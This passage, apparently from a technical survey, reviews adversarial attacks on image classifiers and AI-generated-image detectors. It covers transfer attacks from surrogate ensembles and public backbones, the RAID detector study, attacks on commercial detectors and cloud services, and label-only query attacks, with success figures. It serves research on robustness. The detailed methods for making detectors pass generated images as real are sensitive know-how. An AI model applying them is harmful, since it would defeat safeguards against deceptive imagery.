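When the budget doubles, the estimate doubles but the possible error quadruples. The angle between the gradients therefore predicts transfer well for small changes to smooth classifiers, and much less well for large changes to irregular ones. A smooth surrogate also helps, because the direction the attacker computes stays useful over a greater distance. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* that researchers have since proved upper and lower bounds on transfer that depend on both gradient alignment and smoothness, and that one analysis found that a flat loss around the altered image isn't enough to predict transfer.

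The angle between two classifiers' gradients at the original image can be a poor guide to whether an attack will transfer. *FlyHack* (2026) compared 50 models of a fly's visual system and six ordinary convolutional networks. Convolutional networks of the same size, trained from different random starting points, had an average cosine of −0.08, so the formula predicted no transfer. Yet half of the attacks transferred at a fixed budget of about a third of the image's contrast, which put the altered images far from the point where the cosine applies. When each attack used the smallest change that fooled its surrogate, 29% transferred. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also points out that adversarially trained networks have gradients close to zero on most pixels, so a cosine over all pixels gives weight to many that hardly matter.

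These explanations are mostly compatible because they address different parts of the problem. Shared features must be part of the answer, since smoothness alone can't explain how a new network learned to recognise real cats from altered pictures of dogs. The stability of the loss also matters, because shared features don't fully explain why a simple surrogate works better than a complex one trained on the same data. The overlapping regions describe the result more than they provide a separate cause.

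### Several surrogates, many steps and a chosen label

An attacker can compute one change against several surrogates at once, usually by averaging their losses. In the 10,000-pixel example, if each surrogate has the right sign on 60% of the pixels and their mistakes are independent, adding up their gradients amounts to a majority vote on each pixel. The majority is right on about 65% of the pixels with three surrogates and about 73% with nine. The change needed per pixel falls from five times the white-box change with one surrogate to 3.4 times with three and 2.1 times with nine. If all nine surrogates made the same mistakes, combining them would not help.

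Yao and colleagues generalize this. They derive an upper limit on how far the attacker's change falls short of the one that would most raise the average loss over all the classifiers the target might be. The limit shrinks with more surrogates and grows as the surrogates become more dependent on each other. The mathematics resembles the theory of how classifiers learn from examples, with surrogates in place of training examples.

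One study trained 54 small networks on each of three image datasets and used up to 18 at a time as surrogates to attack a separate, larger network. Adding surrogates consistently raised the attack success rate. The study's theory also counts disagreement among the surrogates' predictions as a benefit, but this disagreement was at most about a tenth the size of the loss, so it contributed little directly. The basic analysis assumes that the surrogates and target come from the same pool of possible models, which is optimistic for an attacker who doesn't know how the operator built the target.

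Running an attack for more steps on a single surrogate can make it transfer worse. The surrogate's gradient partly reflects patterns that the target also learned and partly accidents of the surrogate's training. Once an attack has exhausted the shared patterns, it can still raise the surrogate's loss by exploiting the accidents. Because the total size of the perturbation is limited, these later changes may undo earlier ones that would have worked on the target. Yao and colleagues list several common remedies, including randomly resizing the image at each step and using momentum, which follows a running average of past gradients rather than just the latest one.

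Stopping early does not always help the attacker. When Yao and colleagues ran attacks on groups of surrogates for 20 steps, twice the usual number, the success rate kept rising even in what they call a potential "over-fitting" phase. The danger of overfitting is probably greatest with one complex surrogate.

The attacker may also want a particular wrong label. This makes no difference for a detector with two labels, which has only one wrong answer, but it makes the attack harder when there are a thousand labels. An attacker who will accept any wrong label only has to push the image out of its present class. If a change computed to turn a dog into a teapot makes the target classifier answer "vase", that attacker has still succeeded. An attacker who needs "teapot" has to move the image into that class, so the two classifiers must have similar boundaries for "teapot" as well as for "dog". *Targeted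 Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) therefore counts any label other than the chosen one as a failure. For the same altered images, the success rate for a chosen label can never exceed the rate for any wrong label.

Chosen-label attacks sometimes transfer well. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that fragile features rely on the same patterns as more robust ones, and uses that connection to build chosen-label attacks that transfer effectively.

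### When the target stands on a public backbone

So far the attacker has had to train a surrogate and hope that it resembles the target. Many operators make this easier by building on a public backbone, a large pre-trained network that anyone can download. The backbone B turns an image into a list of numbers, and the operator trains a small private layer, often called the head, to turn that list into a score. For a linear head the score is

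g(x) = w · B(x) + b

where w and b are the private weights. Its input gradient is

∇ₓg(x) = J(x)ᵀ w

where J(x) records how each of the backbone's outputs changes with each pixel. The attacker can compute J(x) exactly on a public copy. The only unknown part of the gradient is w. For ResNet-50, a common backbone, w has 2,048 numbers, while the backbone has more than 20 million weights. The operator has kept the head secret, but most of the calculation is public.

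An attacker can estimate w by training their own head on similar labelled images. They can also ignore w and push the backbone's output as far as possible from its original value, assuming that almost any head will then give a different answer. If the operator has also adjusted the backbone's weights (full fine-tuning), J(x) changes too, and the public copy only approximates the operator's backbone.

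*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 352 image classifiers built on public backbones, with about 20,000 pairings of surrogate and target. Its backbone attack used PGD to push the backbone's output away from its original direction, without labels or knowledge of the head. This attack was nearly as successful as a white-box attack and beat almost all the attacks from surrogates with their own heads. Presumably, using a head trained for the wrong task or in the wrong way gives the attack a worse direction than using no head.

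The surrogate attacks came close to white-box success when the operator had trained only a new head, but were much weaker when the operator had fine-tuned all the weights. The researchers found the backbone attack highly effective in both cases.

Some of the paper's comparisons are less informative than they look. Arakelyan and colleagues report that the backbone attack beat a strong query attack, but they allowed the query attack only 10 queries per image, and they list budgets of 1,000 to 100,000 in their own review of such methods. They also conclude that having the backbone is at least as useful as knowing everything about the target's training except the weights. But the surrogates in that comparison used the same backbone as their targets, so the comparison doesn't show how an attacker without the backbone would do.

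The approach also works on data other than pictures. In *SW-ProxyCE*, Cong, Liu and Wu (2026) attacked private classifiers of brain-wave recordings, using public backbones and no queries. Their attacker averaged the backbone's output for each class over a small set of labelled recordings, and used these averages in place of the missing head. A single gradient step then moved a recording away from its own class's average and towards the others. The attacks transferred to classifiers with only a new head and to fully fine-tuned ones, and worked better than attacks that simply pushed the backbone's output away from its original value. A few labelled examples can therefore supply some of the information that the operator withheld.

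An attacker still has to know or guess which backbone the operator used, although they could attack several popular ones at once. The operator can also change the backbone before deploying it. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) uses this advantage and aims to harden a downloaded backbone once, without losing accuracy on ordinary inputs, so that every classifier built on it resists such attacks.

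## How do the two kinds of attack compare when measured?

The cleanest way to measure what an attacker loses without a classifier's weights is to attack it twice with the same images and perturbation budget, once using its own gradients and once using a surrogate's. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) did this in *RAID* for seven detectors of AI-generated images. They took 4,800 photographs from the web and had four image generators each make a counterpart from the photograph's caption, which gave 24,000 images in all. They gave each generated image the same file format and compression as its photograph, so that a detector couldn't use either to tell them apart. The main comparison used 5,000 images, a fifth of them photographs.

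Three of the detectors use CLIP, a large public network that learned to match pictures with captions. Two are versions of ResNet-50, and one uses ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. The seventh is a modified ResNet-50 that evaluates an image in patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Before any attack, the seven detectors had AUROCs from 0.73 to 0.99.

### Seven detectors with and without their weights

Every attack used ten steps of PGD. The table gives the results for a budget of 16/255, with each detector labelled by its first author and network. The figures are relative falls in AUROC, in percent, so a drop from 0.90 to 0.45 is a fall of 50%. The white-box attacks are in bold. In the last row, the attacker averaged the losses of the six detectors other than the target.

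| Attack computed on | Chen CLIP | Koutlis CLIP | Ojha CLIP | Corvi ResNet | Wang ResNet | Chen ConvNeXt | Cavia patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen CLIP | **100** | 95.4 | 91.6 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 46.3 | 27.8 |
| Koutlis CLIP | 89.3 | **93.7** | 77.6 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 52.4 | 31.8 |
| Ojha CLIP | 95.3 | 92.4 | **100** | 4.2 | 5.5 | 21.6 | 28.6 |
| Corvi ResNet | 7.5 | 41.4 | 9.9 | **100** | 99.3 | 90.8 | 59.4 |
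| Wang ResNet | 2.2 | 35.2 | 7.3 | 93.3 | **100** | 65.9 | 56.5 |
| Chen ConvNeXt | 17.0 | 26.9 | 3.4 | 7.7 | 3.6 | **96.9** | 34.5 |
| Cavia patches | 0.6 | 18.5 | 4.3 | 7.6 | 4.2 | 5.9 | **100** |
| The other six together | 97.6 | 94.3 | 86.5 | 87.0 | 73.5 | 78.2 | 54.7 |

An attacker with access to a detector's own gradients can cut the AUROC of any of the seven detectors by at least 93.7%. For five of them, the AUROC rounds to 0.00, which means that nearly every altered generated image scored below nearly every altered photograph. Attacks that use one of the other detectors as a surrogate cut the AUROC by between 0.6% and 99.3%. The average over the 42 pairings is about 35%, which is what an attacker could expect from picking a surrogate at random. Attacks that use all six other detectors together cut the AUROC by between 54.7% and 97.6%, with an average of 82%.

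The white-box figures are probably a little too low. The Koutlis detector fell by less as the budget grew, from 96.1% at 8/255 to 93.7% at 16/255 and 91.6% at 32/255. An attack computed on the Chen CLIP detector also hurt it slightly more than the attack that used its own gradients. Both results are warning signs in the checklist by Carlini and colleagues, and they suggest that ten steps weren't enough to find the most damaging change for this detector. The differences are only a few points, so they hardly affect the comparison.

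### Why the choice of surrogate matters so much

How well an attack transfers depends mostly on the detectors' backbones. Attacks transfer well among the three CLIP detectors, with falls of 78% to 95%, and between the two ResNet detectors, with falls of 93% and 99%, as one would expect of detectors that share a backbone. But an attack computed on any of the CLIP detectors has little effect on the ResNet ones.

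Shared training data is another possible explanation. Eddoubi and colleagues retrained four of the detectors (Cavia, Corvi, Ojha and Wang) on the same images because most of the published versions did badly on the test set. The original Wang and Cavia detectors had AUROCs of 0.46 and 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. Retraining may have made the two ResNet detectors more alike than they would be in practice, but shared data can't be the main reason for the pattern. The Ojha detector was trained on the same images as the ResNet detectors, yet attacks hardly transferred between them in either direction. Attacks transferred very well between the Ojha detector and the other two CLIP detectors, which Eddoubi and colleagues had not retrained.

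Some attacks transfer much better in one direction than the other. An attack computed on the Corvi detector cut the ConvNeXt detector's AUROC by 90.8%, but an attack computed on ConvNeXt cut Corvi's by only 7.7%. Gradient alignment can't explain this difference, because the angle between the two gradients is the same whichever detector is the surrogate. The size of the target's gradient and the stability of the surrogate's loss do change when the detectors swap roles, so either could explain it.

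For six of the seven targets, the best single surrogate did more damage than the six together. Against the Wang detector, the Corvi detector alone caused a fall of 99.3%, while all six together caused a fall of 73.5%. Surrogates in a group have to share one budget, and the attack uses part of it to fool detectors that have little in common with the target. But an attacker who doesn't know the target's network doesn't know which surrogate is best, and using the group protects against a bad guess, which may achieve almost nothing.

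The group also had surrogates closely related to some of the targets, an advantage that a real attacker might lack. The surrogates for each CLIP detector included two other CLIP detectors, and those for each ResNet detector included the other ResNet detector. The ConvNeXt and patch detectors had no close relative among their surrogates. The patch detector was the hardest to fool by transfer, but the ConvNeXt detector still lost 78% of its AUROC.

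A larger budget or a better attack narrows the gap between transfer and white-box attacks. With PGD on the six surrogates, the average fall was 71% at a budget of 8/255, 82% at 16/255 and 89% at 32/255. Eddoubi and colleagues also tried the Common Weakness Attack, which is designed to transfer from groups of surrogates. Its average fall was 86% at 8/255, more than PGD's with twice the budget. At 32/255 the two attacks were about equal.

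The extra budget makes the changes easier to see. On a standard measure of structural similarity, where identical images score 1, the altered images in the released dataset averaged 0.85 at a budget of 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255. Eddoubi and colleagues decline to call them imperceptible. White-box attacks already caused falls of at least 96% at 8/255, so an attacker with the weights can also succeed with less visible changes.

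### What a fall in AUROC means

Eddoubi and colleagues call the relative fall in AUROC the "attack success rate", but this differs from the share of images that evade the detector. Suppose a detector gives every photograph a score of 0.3 and every generated image a score of 0.7, and an attack can move any score by 0.25. If the attacker alters only the generated images, their scores drop to 0.45. With a threshold of 0.5, they all evade the detector. But they still rank above every photograph, so the AUROC stays at 1 and the "attack success rate" is zero.

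If the attack also alters the photographs, raising their scores to 0.55, every photograph ranks above every generated image. The AUROC then drops to 0 and the "success rate" is 100%, although no additional generated image has evaded the detector. Eddoubi and colleagues altered both kinds of image, which is partly why so many AUROCs fell far below 0.5. Altering a photograph could help someone who wants people to dismiss it as fake, but an attacker who only wants to pass off generated pictures has no reason to do it. The figures in the table therefore allow a comparison between attacks on the same detector, but they don't give the evasion rate its operator would see.

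The same percentage loss can also matter more for some detectors than for others. A 20% loss lowers an AUROC of 0.99 to 0.79, which may still be useful for some purposes, but it lowers an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.56, which is not much better than chance.

To test whether spoiling the images was enough to explain the damage, Eddoubi and colleagues added random noise within the same budgets. Averaged over the seven detectors, the noise lowered the AUROC by 9.8% to 15.9%, while the six-surrogate attack lowered it by 64.8% to 86.8% on the same images. The comparison slightly favours the attack, because PGD tends to push pixels to the limit of the budget, while the noise followed a bell curve cut off at that limit and so moved many pixels by less. But this advantage seems far too small to account for the difference.

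The main results also assume that the image reaches the detector unchanged after the attack. The researchers saved the altered images without lossy compression, whereas a website might shrink or recompress an upload. In a separate test at 16/255, they applied JPEG compression at quality 75 after the six-surrogate attack. The fall for the CLIP detectors shrank from 86.5–97.6% to 45.2–67.2%. Compression helped the other four detectors little, and their falls were still 55.6–83.2%. Reducing the images to 64 by 64 pixels weakened the attack more but also destroyed most of the picture. An attacker could account for such processing when computing the change, but Eddoubi and colleagues expect this to make the attack transfer less well.

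### Detectors that had no part in the attack

Real targets are less closely related to the surrogates than the seven detectors were to each other. Eddoubi and colleagues therefore computed one set of altered images on all seven and tried it on five recent detectors that other teams had trained on other data. These are the results at 16/255:

| Detector | AUROC, unaltered images | AUROC, altered images | Relative fall |
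|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.70 | 0.56 | 20.0% |
| AIDE | 0.78 | 0.60 | 22.1% |
| DDD | 0.89 | 0.67 | 24.9% |
| DDA | 0.93 | 0.34 | 62.9% |
| OmniAID | 0.78 | 0.15 | 81.1% |

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, so the first three falls are more serious than they look. Effort lost about 70% of its AUROC above 0.5, AIDE 64% and DDD 56%. The other two classifiers fell below 0.5.

The attack had less effect on four simpler detectors, each a linear classifier trained on top of a pre-trained network. Their AUROCs fell by 12.6% to 27.7%. All four were trained on the same image dataset as the retrained surrogates, which is more evidence that shared data doesn't guarantee transfer. For three of them the fall was under 15%, within the range that random noise produced on the original seven detectors. The noise test didn't cover these four, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the attack's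 direction caused.

Eddoubi and colleagues also tried the altered images on two commercial detectors, Sightengine and Hive, whose weights are private. They sent each service 50 generated images before and after the attack, along with 50 unaltered photographs. Both services labelled all the photographs correctly. Sightengine recognised 66% of the generated images before the attack and none after it. Hive recognised 60% before and 44% after, a net loss of eight images. These results are closer to what an operator would want to know, because they count the generated images recognised at a fixed threshold of 0.5. But the sample is small, the researchers don't state the budget for this test, and both services missed at least a third of the generated images even before the attack.

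The researchers also tested a picture of an explosion that had spread on social media in 2023 and briefly affected the stock market. Sightengine classified it as fake with 70% confidence. After they added a change computed on the Corvi detector alone, Sightengine classified it as real with 91% confidence. This shows that access to one public detector can be enough to fool a private one, though a single picture reveals little about how often the attack works.

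### Earlier attacks on detectors and cloud services

In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (2020), Nicholas Carlini and Hany Farid had already attacked such a detector, a classifier with an AUROC of 0.95. Eddoubi and colleagues report that the white-box attack reduced the AUROC to 0.0005 and the black-box attack reduced it to 0.22. These relative falls of 99.9% and 77% are similar to the results for white-box and six-surrogate attacks five years later. The newer detectors were apparently no more resistant to attack, although they were far better at recognising the output of newer image generators.

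Transfer attacks did much worse in the largest early test on commercial systems. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked the image-recognition services of Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba. They applied 180 combinations of surrogate, training method and attack, using nine attacks in all, to the same 200 photographs, producing 36,000 altered images. Each pixel value could change by up to 0.1, or about 25 of the 255 steps, which sometimes left visible noise.

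The services return several labels from their own lists, each with a confidence. A photograph of a baseball might come back as "sports", "sphere" and "baseball". Mao and colleagues therefore listed acceptable answers for each of the ten classes in the photographs, and counted an image as misclassified if the service gave none of them with enough confidence. The average misclassification rate for surrogates of the ResNet family was 23.2% for Google, 19.3% for Baidu, 7.1% for Amazon and 6.4% for Alibaba. These rates cover every altered image, including any that the service would have got wrong anyway. The confidence cut-offs also differed, and the researchers warn against using the figures to rank the companies.

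They also tested gender classification on three of the services, since Google's did not offer it. The services labelled 2.8% to 8.2% of the altered images of women as men, and 3.6% to 11.7% of the altered images of men as women. Baidu made more mistakes on men and Alibaba more on women, so an attack can affect groups of people unequally.

These averages describe an attacker who picks a method at random. Three of the nine attacks look for the smallest change that fools the surrogate, and such a change rarely fools other models. The one-step fast gradient sign method misled the object-recognition services about seven percentage points more often than multi-step PGD did. PGD does better in white-box tests, but here its extra steps probably overfit the surrogate.

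The effect of the choice of surrogate was less predictable. Pre-training made the surrogates more accurate, but attacks computed on them caused slightly fewer misclassifications in the object test and slightly more in the gender test. Among four surrogates from one family, with 11, 13, 16 and 19 layers, the one with 16 was clearly the most effective. The simplest surrogate was therefore not always the best, although Demontis and colleagues' results with much smaller networks might suggest that it would be.

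The most surprising result is that an attack that used no gradients had success rates well above the averages for the gradient attacks on all four services. Mao and colleagues raised or lowered every pixel value by the full 0.1 at random, and tried up to 1,000 such patterns per image until the surrogate misclassified it. Google's service misclassified 39.1% of the resulting images, Baidu's 36.7%, Alibaba's 25.4% and Amazon's 16.5%. Checking the patterns on a surrogate may have helped, but random changes this large probably cause many of the errors by making the picture hard to recognise. So the misclassification rates in this study don't measure how well gradient attacks transfer. One would have to subtract the effect of equally large noise, as the RAID experiment allows.

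### What makes transfer fail

In many laboratory tests, the attacker trains the surrogate on the same data as the target, which is a considerable advantage. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, removed this advantage in stages. They trained 72 classifiers for three tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. The classifiers differed in the source of their training images (Bing or Google), the smaller class's share of the training set (20% to 50%), and their network design (one of three). The researchers then computed attacks on every classifier and tried them on every other classifier for the same task.

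A difference in network design between the surrogate and target weakened the attacks most. Most attacks nearly stopped working when the designs differed, in line with the RAID results, but many transferred well between networks of the same design, even if the training images came from different search engines. Transfer across designs was poor even though Alecci and colleagues let the attacks change the images a great deal. They required an average structural similarity of only 0.4, which allows more damage than RAID's images show at 32/255.

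The balance of the training data also mattered. When the target had been trained on four times as many dogs as cats, attackers could easily make it mistake a cat for a dog, but the reverse was very hard. A classifier trained on such data tends to favour the common class. Alecci and colleagues point out that data on malware and hate speech are often unbalanced in this way. If a filter has seen relatively few harmful examples, it is easier to make it mistake a harmful input for a harmless one, which is what an evader wants.

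The evidence on data sources is weaker. For the men-and-women task, attacks from surrogates trained on Bing images to targets trained on Google images worked better than attacks in the opposite direction. This shows that the choice of source can matter. But because the surrogate and target had different sources in both cases, the comparison doesn't measure how much an attacker loses when the sources don't match.

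Alecci and colleagues also compared each of seven computed attacks with each of six edits that need no surrogate, such as blurring the image or covering part of it with a black square. The edits did better in 79 of 336 comparisons for bicycles and motorbikes, 81 for cats and dogs, and 101 for men and women, mostly where the network designs differed. An attacker with a poor surrogate may therefore do better with simple edits.

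Operators can also make transfer harder through adversarial training. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested 13 attacks that don't need the target's weights, some based on transfer and some on queries, against adversarially trained classifiers, using ImageNet photographs and a budget of 4/255. LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, changed the label of 87.39% of images on an ordinary classifier but only 2.17% on one adversarially trained with a method from 2020. They found that classifiers that resist white-box attacks generally also resist attacks that don't need the weights.

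The attacker can respond by using an adversarially trained surrogate, which raised the success rate by an average of 6.49 percentage points across attacks and targets. For BASES, an attack that combines several surrogates with feedback from the target, it raised the rate against the most robust classifiers from 1.26% to 12.55%. Most of the transfer rates in this section come from targets without adversarial training and from budgets two to eight times as large, so they are probably a poor guide to attacks on adversarially trained classifiers.

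### Detectors that reconstruct the image

Adversarial training may not help every kind of detector. Some rely on the fact that a diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, can reproduce generated images more faithfully than photographs. The best-known version uses the diffusion model to turn the image into noise and back, then measures how far the result differs from the original. A small difference suggests that the image is generated.

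Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Fragile Reconstruction*, attacked three methods of this type, called DIRE, LaRE² and AEROBLADE. They prepared each method for four generators, making 12 detectors, and tested each detector on 5,000 photographs and 5,000 generated images. White-box attacks with a budget of 8/255 reduced the accuracy of every detector to nearly 0%. The differences these detectors measure are so small that a slight change to the image can swamp them, and Jiang and colleagues give this as the reason adversarial training was of limited use.

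They then computed attacks on one method and tried them on another. For each pair of methods, the average accuracy after the attack was between 49.3% and 52.0%. Jiang and colleagues describe this as a fully black-box test in which the attacker knows neither the method nor the generator behind the training data. That description is slightly too strong, because the averages cover all 16 combinations of generators, including the four in which the surrogate and target were trained on data from the same generator. All the surrogates were also reconstruction detectors, so the results don't show whether an attack computed on another kind of detector, such as a CLIP detector, would work.

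An accuracy of 50% does not by itself show that an evasion attack succeeded. Half of the test images were generated, so a detector that gives every image the same label scores exactly 50%. AEROBLADE probably did this, since its accuracy was 50.00% with no variation between combinations. If it labelled every image a photograph, all the generated images evaded detection. Labelling every image as generated would make the detector just as useless, because it would reject every photograph, but no generated image would evade it.

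### Which results can be compared

The table below collects the main measurements. "Fall" means the relative fall in AUROC.

| Source | Target | What the attacker had | Budget | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eddoubi and colleagues | Seven image detectors | The target's weights | 16/255 | Fall | 93.7–100% |
| Same | Same seven | One other detector | 16/255 | Fall | 0.6–99.3% |
| Same | Same seven | The six other detectors | 16/255 | Fall | 54.7–97.6% |
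| Same | Same seven | Random noise only | 8/255 to 32/255 | Fall, averaged over detectors | 9.8–15.9% |
| Same | Five independent detectors | The original seven detectors | 16/255 | Fall | 20.0–81.1% |
| Same | Two commercial detectors | The original seven detectors | Not stated | Share of generated images recognised | 66% to 0%; 60% to 44% |
| Carlini and Farid | One image classifier | The target's weights | Not stated here | AUROC | 0.95 to 0.0005 |
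| Same | Same classifier | No weights | Not stated here | AUROC | 0.95 to 0.22 |
| Mao and colleagues | Four cloud services | Own surrogates | About 25/255 | Share of altered images misclassified | 6.4–23.2% |
| Djilani and colleagues | Ordinary ImageNet classifier | Surrogate (LGV attack) | 4/255 | Share of labels changed | 87.39% |
| Same | Adversarially trained classifier | Surrogate (LGV attack) | 4/255 | Share of labels changed | 2.17% |
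| Jiang and colleagues | Twelve reconstruction detectors | The target's weights | 8/255 | Accuracy on both kinds of image | Nearly 0% |
| Same | Same detectors | A detector using another method | 8/255 | Accuracy on both kinds of image | 49.3–52.0% |

The first three rows give the best comparison of white-box and transfer attacks because only the attacker's access changes. The noise row is a rough baseline for them. The two rows for Carlini and Farid can also be compared with each other, as can the two for Jiang and colleagues, keeping in mind that 50% is chance. The pair from Djilani and colleagues compares two targets under the same transfer attack, so it measures the effect of adversarial training, not access.

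Comparisons between studies are much less reliable. The 6.4% for Alibaba and the 81.1% for OmniAID don't show that cloud services are harder targets, because one figure is a share of images and the other a fall in AUROC, and the surrogates, tasks and budgets all differ. The five independent detectors share a budget and a measure with the first three rows, but Eddoubi and colleagues report no white-box attacks on those five, so we can't tell from their results how much protection came from the attacker's lack of access to the weights.

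## What can an attacker learn from queries alone?

A transfer attack relies on a surrogate model, which may not resemble the target. An attacker who can submit inputs to the target and see the results can study it directly. Each result gives a little information about how the target's score changes near an image, and enough results can substitute for the input gradient. How well withholding the weights protects the target therefore depends partly on how many queries an attacker needs and whether the operator can stop the attacker before then.

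### Estimating the gradient from scores

Suppose the target returns its score g(x) for any image. To learn how the score depends on one pixel, the attacker can submit the image with that pixel slightly brighter and again with it slightly darker:

gradient at pixel i ≈ [g(x + h·eᵢ) − g(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

where h is a small number and eᵢ stands for a change to pixel i alone. This calculation, called a finite difference, takes two queries per pixel value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so one gradient costs 301,056 queries, and ten steps of PGD cost about three million. Reusing the score of the unaltered image as the second point would halve the cost but make the estimate less accurate. In general, a gradient consists of n unknown numbers and each score difference supplies one equation, so a complete gradient takes at least n differences.

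Later methods save queries mainly by accepting a rough gradient. One of them, natural evolution strategies (NES), appears among the six query attacks that Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) examine in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*. It changes all the pixels at once, using random patterns u₁ to uₘ. In a simplified form, the estimate is

ĝ = (1/σm) · Σₖ [g(x + σuₖ) − g(x)] · uₖ

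where σ sets the strength of the patterns. A pattern that raises the score enters the sum with a plus sign and one that lowers it with a minus sign, so the sum leans towards the true gradient. The cost is m + 1 queries, whatever the number of pixels.

The linear classifier with 10,000 pixels and weights of ±0.01 shows how rough the estimate can be. A white-box attacker needed to change each pixel by 0.01. With exact scores, an attacker who moves each pixel according to the sign of the NES estimate would need these changes:

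| Random patterns | Pixels with the right sign | Change needed per pixel | In steps of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 0.125 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 62% | 0.040 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 84% | 0.015 | 4 |

An attacker can thus find a change of 10/255 with about 1,000 queries, while finding the smallest possible change by finite differences would take 20,000. Attacks on real networks also seem to work with poor gradient estimates. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which having the right signs for the largest 20% to 30% of gradient components gave success rates above 70%.

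An attacker can also reduce the number of unknowns by treating neighbouring pixels as a block. With blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, the same colour image has 2,352 values instead of 150,528. Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, changes random squares and keeps the changes that raise the loss. Liu and colleagues found that in convolutional networks, the signs of the gradient's largest components change almost from one pixel to the next. Blocks therefore can't reproduce the true gradient, but the attacker only needs a direction that leads to a misclassification.

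### Following the boundary when there are only labels

If the target returns only labels, a finite difference is nearly always zero, because a small change to the input alters the label only near the decision boundary. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains that this confines label-only attacks to a narrow region near that boundary.

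The attacker finds the boundary by starting from an image that already has the label the attacker wants. If the goal is to pass off a generated picture as real, the starting image can be any photograph the detector accepts. The label changes somewhere on the line between the two images, and the attacker can find that point by repeatedly halving the interval. Ten queries locate it to within a thousandth of the line's length.

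At that point on the boundary, small random patterns added to the image push it to one side or the other. The attacker averages the patterns, counting those that give the wrong label as positive and those that give the right one as negative. This average estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary, which is also the direction of the score's gradient there. HopSkipJump, an attack from 2020, moves the image in that direction, returns to the boundary at a point closer to the generated picture that the attacker wants to pass off, and repeats these steps. The image keeps its wrong label throughout and gradually comes to look like the generated picture.

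RayS, also from 2020, avoids estimating a gradient. It moves every pixel up or down by the same amount and measures how large that amount must be to change the label. It then reverses the direction for a block of pixels and keeps the reversal if a smaller amount now changes it (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023, *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*).

In the linear example, suppose the starting directions are right for 51% of the pixels, so the label changes when every pixel moves by 0.5. The attacker reverses the directions for a block of 100 pixels, 70 of which were wrong. The number of right directions minus wrong ones rises from 200 to 280, and the label now changes at about 0.36 per pixel. The attacker never learns which of the 100 directions were wrong, only that the reversal helped. They continue with smaller blocks until the change needed per pixel is within the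 perturbation budget.

### How many queries attacks have needed

The first label-only method, the Boundary Attack of 2018, needed over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. Debenedetti and colleagues report that its successors cut this by one to three orders of magnitude. At the time, attacks needed far more queries when the target returned less information. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (Juuti, Atli and Asokan, 2019) reports median counts for an early NES attack that had to produce a chosen label on ImageNet photographs: about 10,000 queries when the target returned the probability of every class, about 50,000 when it returned only the top class with its score, and apparently 2.7 million when it returned labels alone.

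Label-only attacks now need far fewer queries. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, tested attacks that must reach a chosen label, while Liu and colleagues accepted any wrong label. All the results in this table are for undefended ImageNet classifiers that return only labels:

| Test | Attack | Label wanted | Budget | Queries | Images on which it succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
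| Debenedetti and colleagues | HopSkipJump | Any wrong one | 8/255 | 3,591 | About half |
| Same | RayS | Any wrong one | 8/255 | 328 | About half |
| Liu and colleagues | RayS | Any wrong one | About 13/255 | 50 | 16.5% |
| Same | Their own | Any wrong one | About 13/255 | 50 | 55.0% |
| Same | RayS | Any wrong one | About 13/255 | 1,000 | 89.5% |
| Same | Their own | Any wrong one | About 13/255 | 1,000 | 97.5% |
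| Yuan and colleagues | Their own | A chosen one | 51/255 | 5,000 | 40.2% |

Attacks that accept any wrong label have recently improved mostly in the first hundred queries, since RayS already succeeded on nine images in ten within 1,000. Forcing a chosen label remains much harder, even with a query budget about four times as large. Yuan and colleagues' attack succeeded 40.2% of the time with one example image of the chosen class and 77.4% with 30.

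One version of the attack by Liu and colleagues succeeded on 20.5% of images within five queries. Each query reveals only whether the label is still right, so five queries give at most five bits of information, far too little to describe a gradient. The success must have come mostly from the starting pattern, which is computed from the image's own mix of coarse and fine detail without any queries. Success with very few queries is therefore stronger evidence that ordinary classifiers are weak against well-chosen patterns of this strength than that attackers can learn quickly.

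Liu and colleagues also attacked four commercial image-labelling services with the same budget. They report success rates of 100% for Imagga and Google, 90% for Baidu and 75% for Tencent, with an average of about 20 queries. Mao and colleagues measured much lower rates for transfer attacks on Google and Baidu, but the two sets of results may not be comparable because Mao and colleagues accepted several correct answers for each photograph.

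Adversarial training also helps against query-based attacks. Within 1,000 queries, two versions of the attack by Liu and colleagues succeeded on about half of the images against an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier and on 21% to 22.5% against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier. Yuan and colleagues tried to make CIFAR-10 classifiers output a chosen label within 5,000 queries, and succeeded 5.7% of the time against an adversarially trained classifier, compared with 81% against an undefended one.

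These results come mostly from classifiers with many classes, so it is uncertain how well they apply to a detector with two labels. A detector may be easier to attack because the attacker doesn't have to reach one particular class out of a thousand. But the attacker can succeed only by crossing a single boundary, whereas a thousand-class classifier has 999 wrong labels for each input, and the nearest boundary may be very close.

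### Copying the classifier

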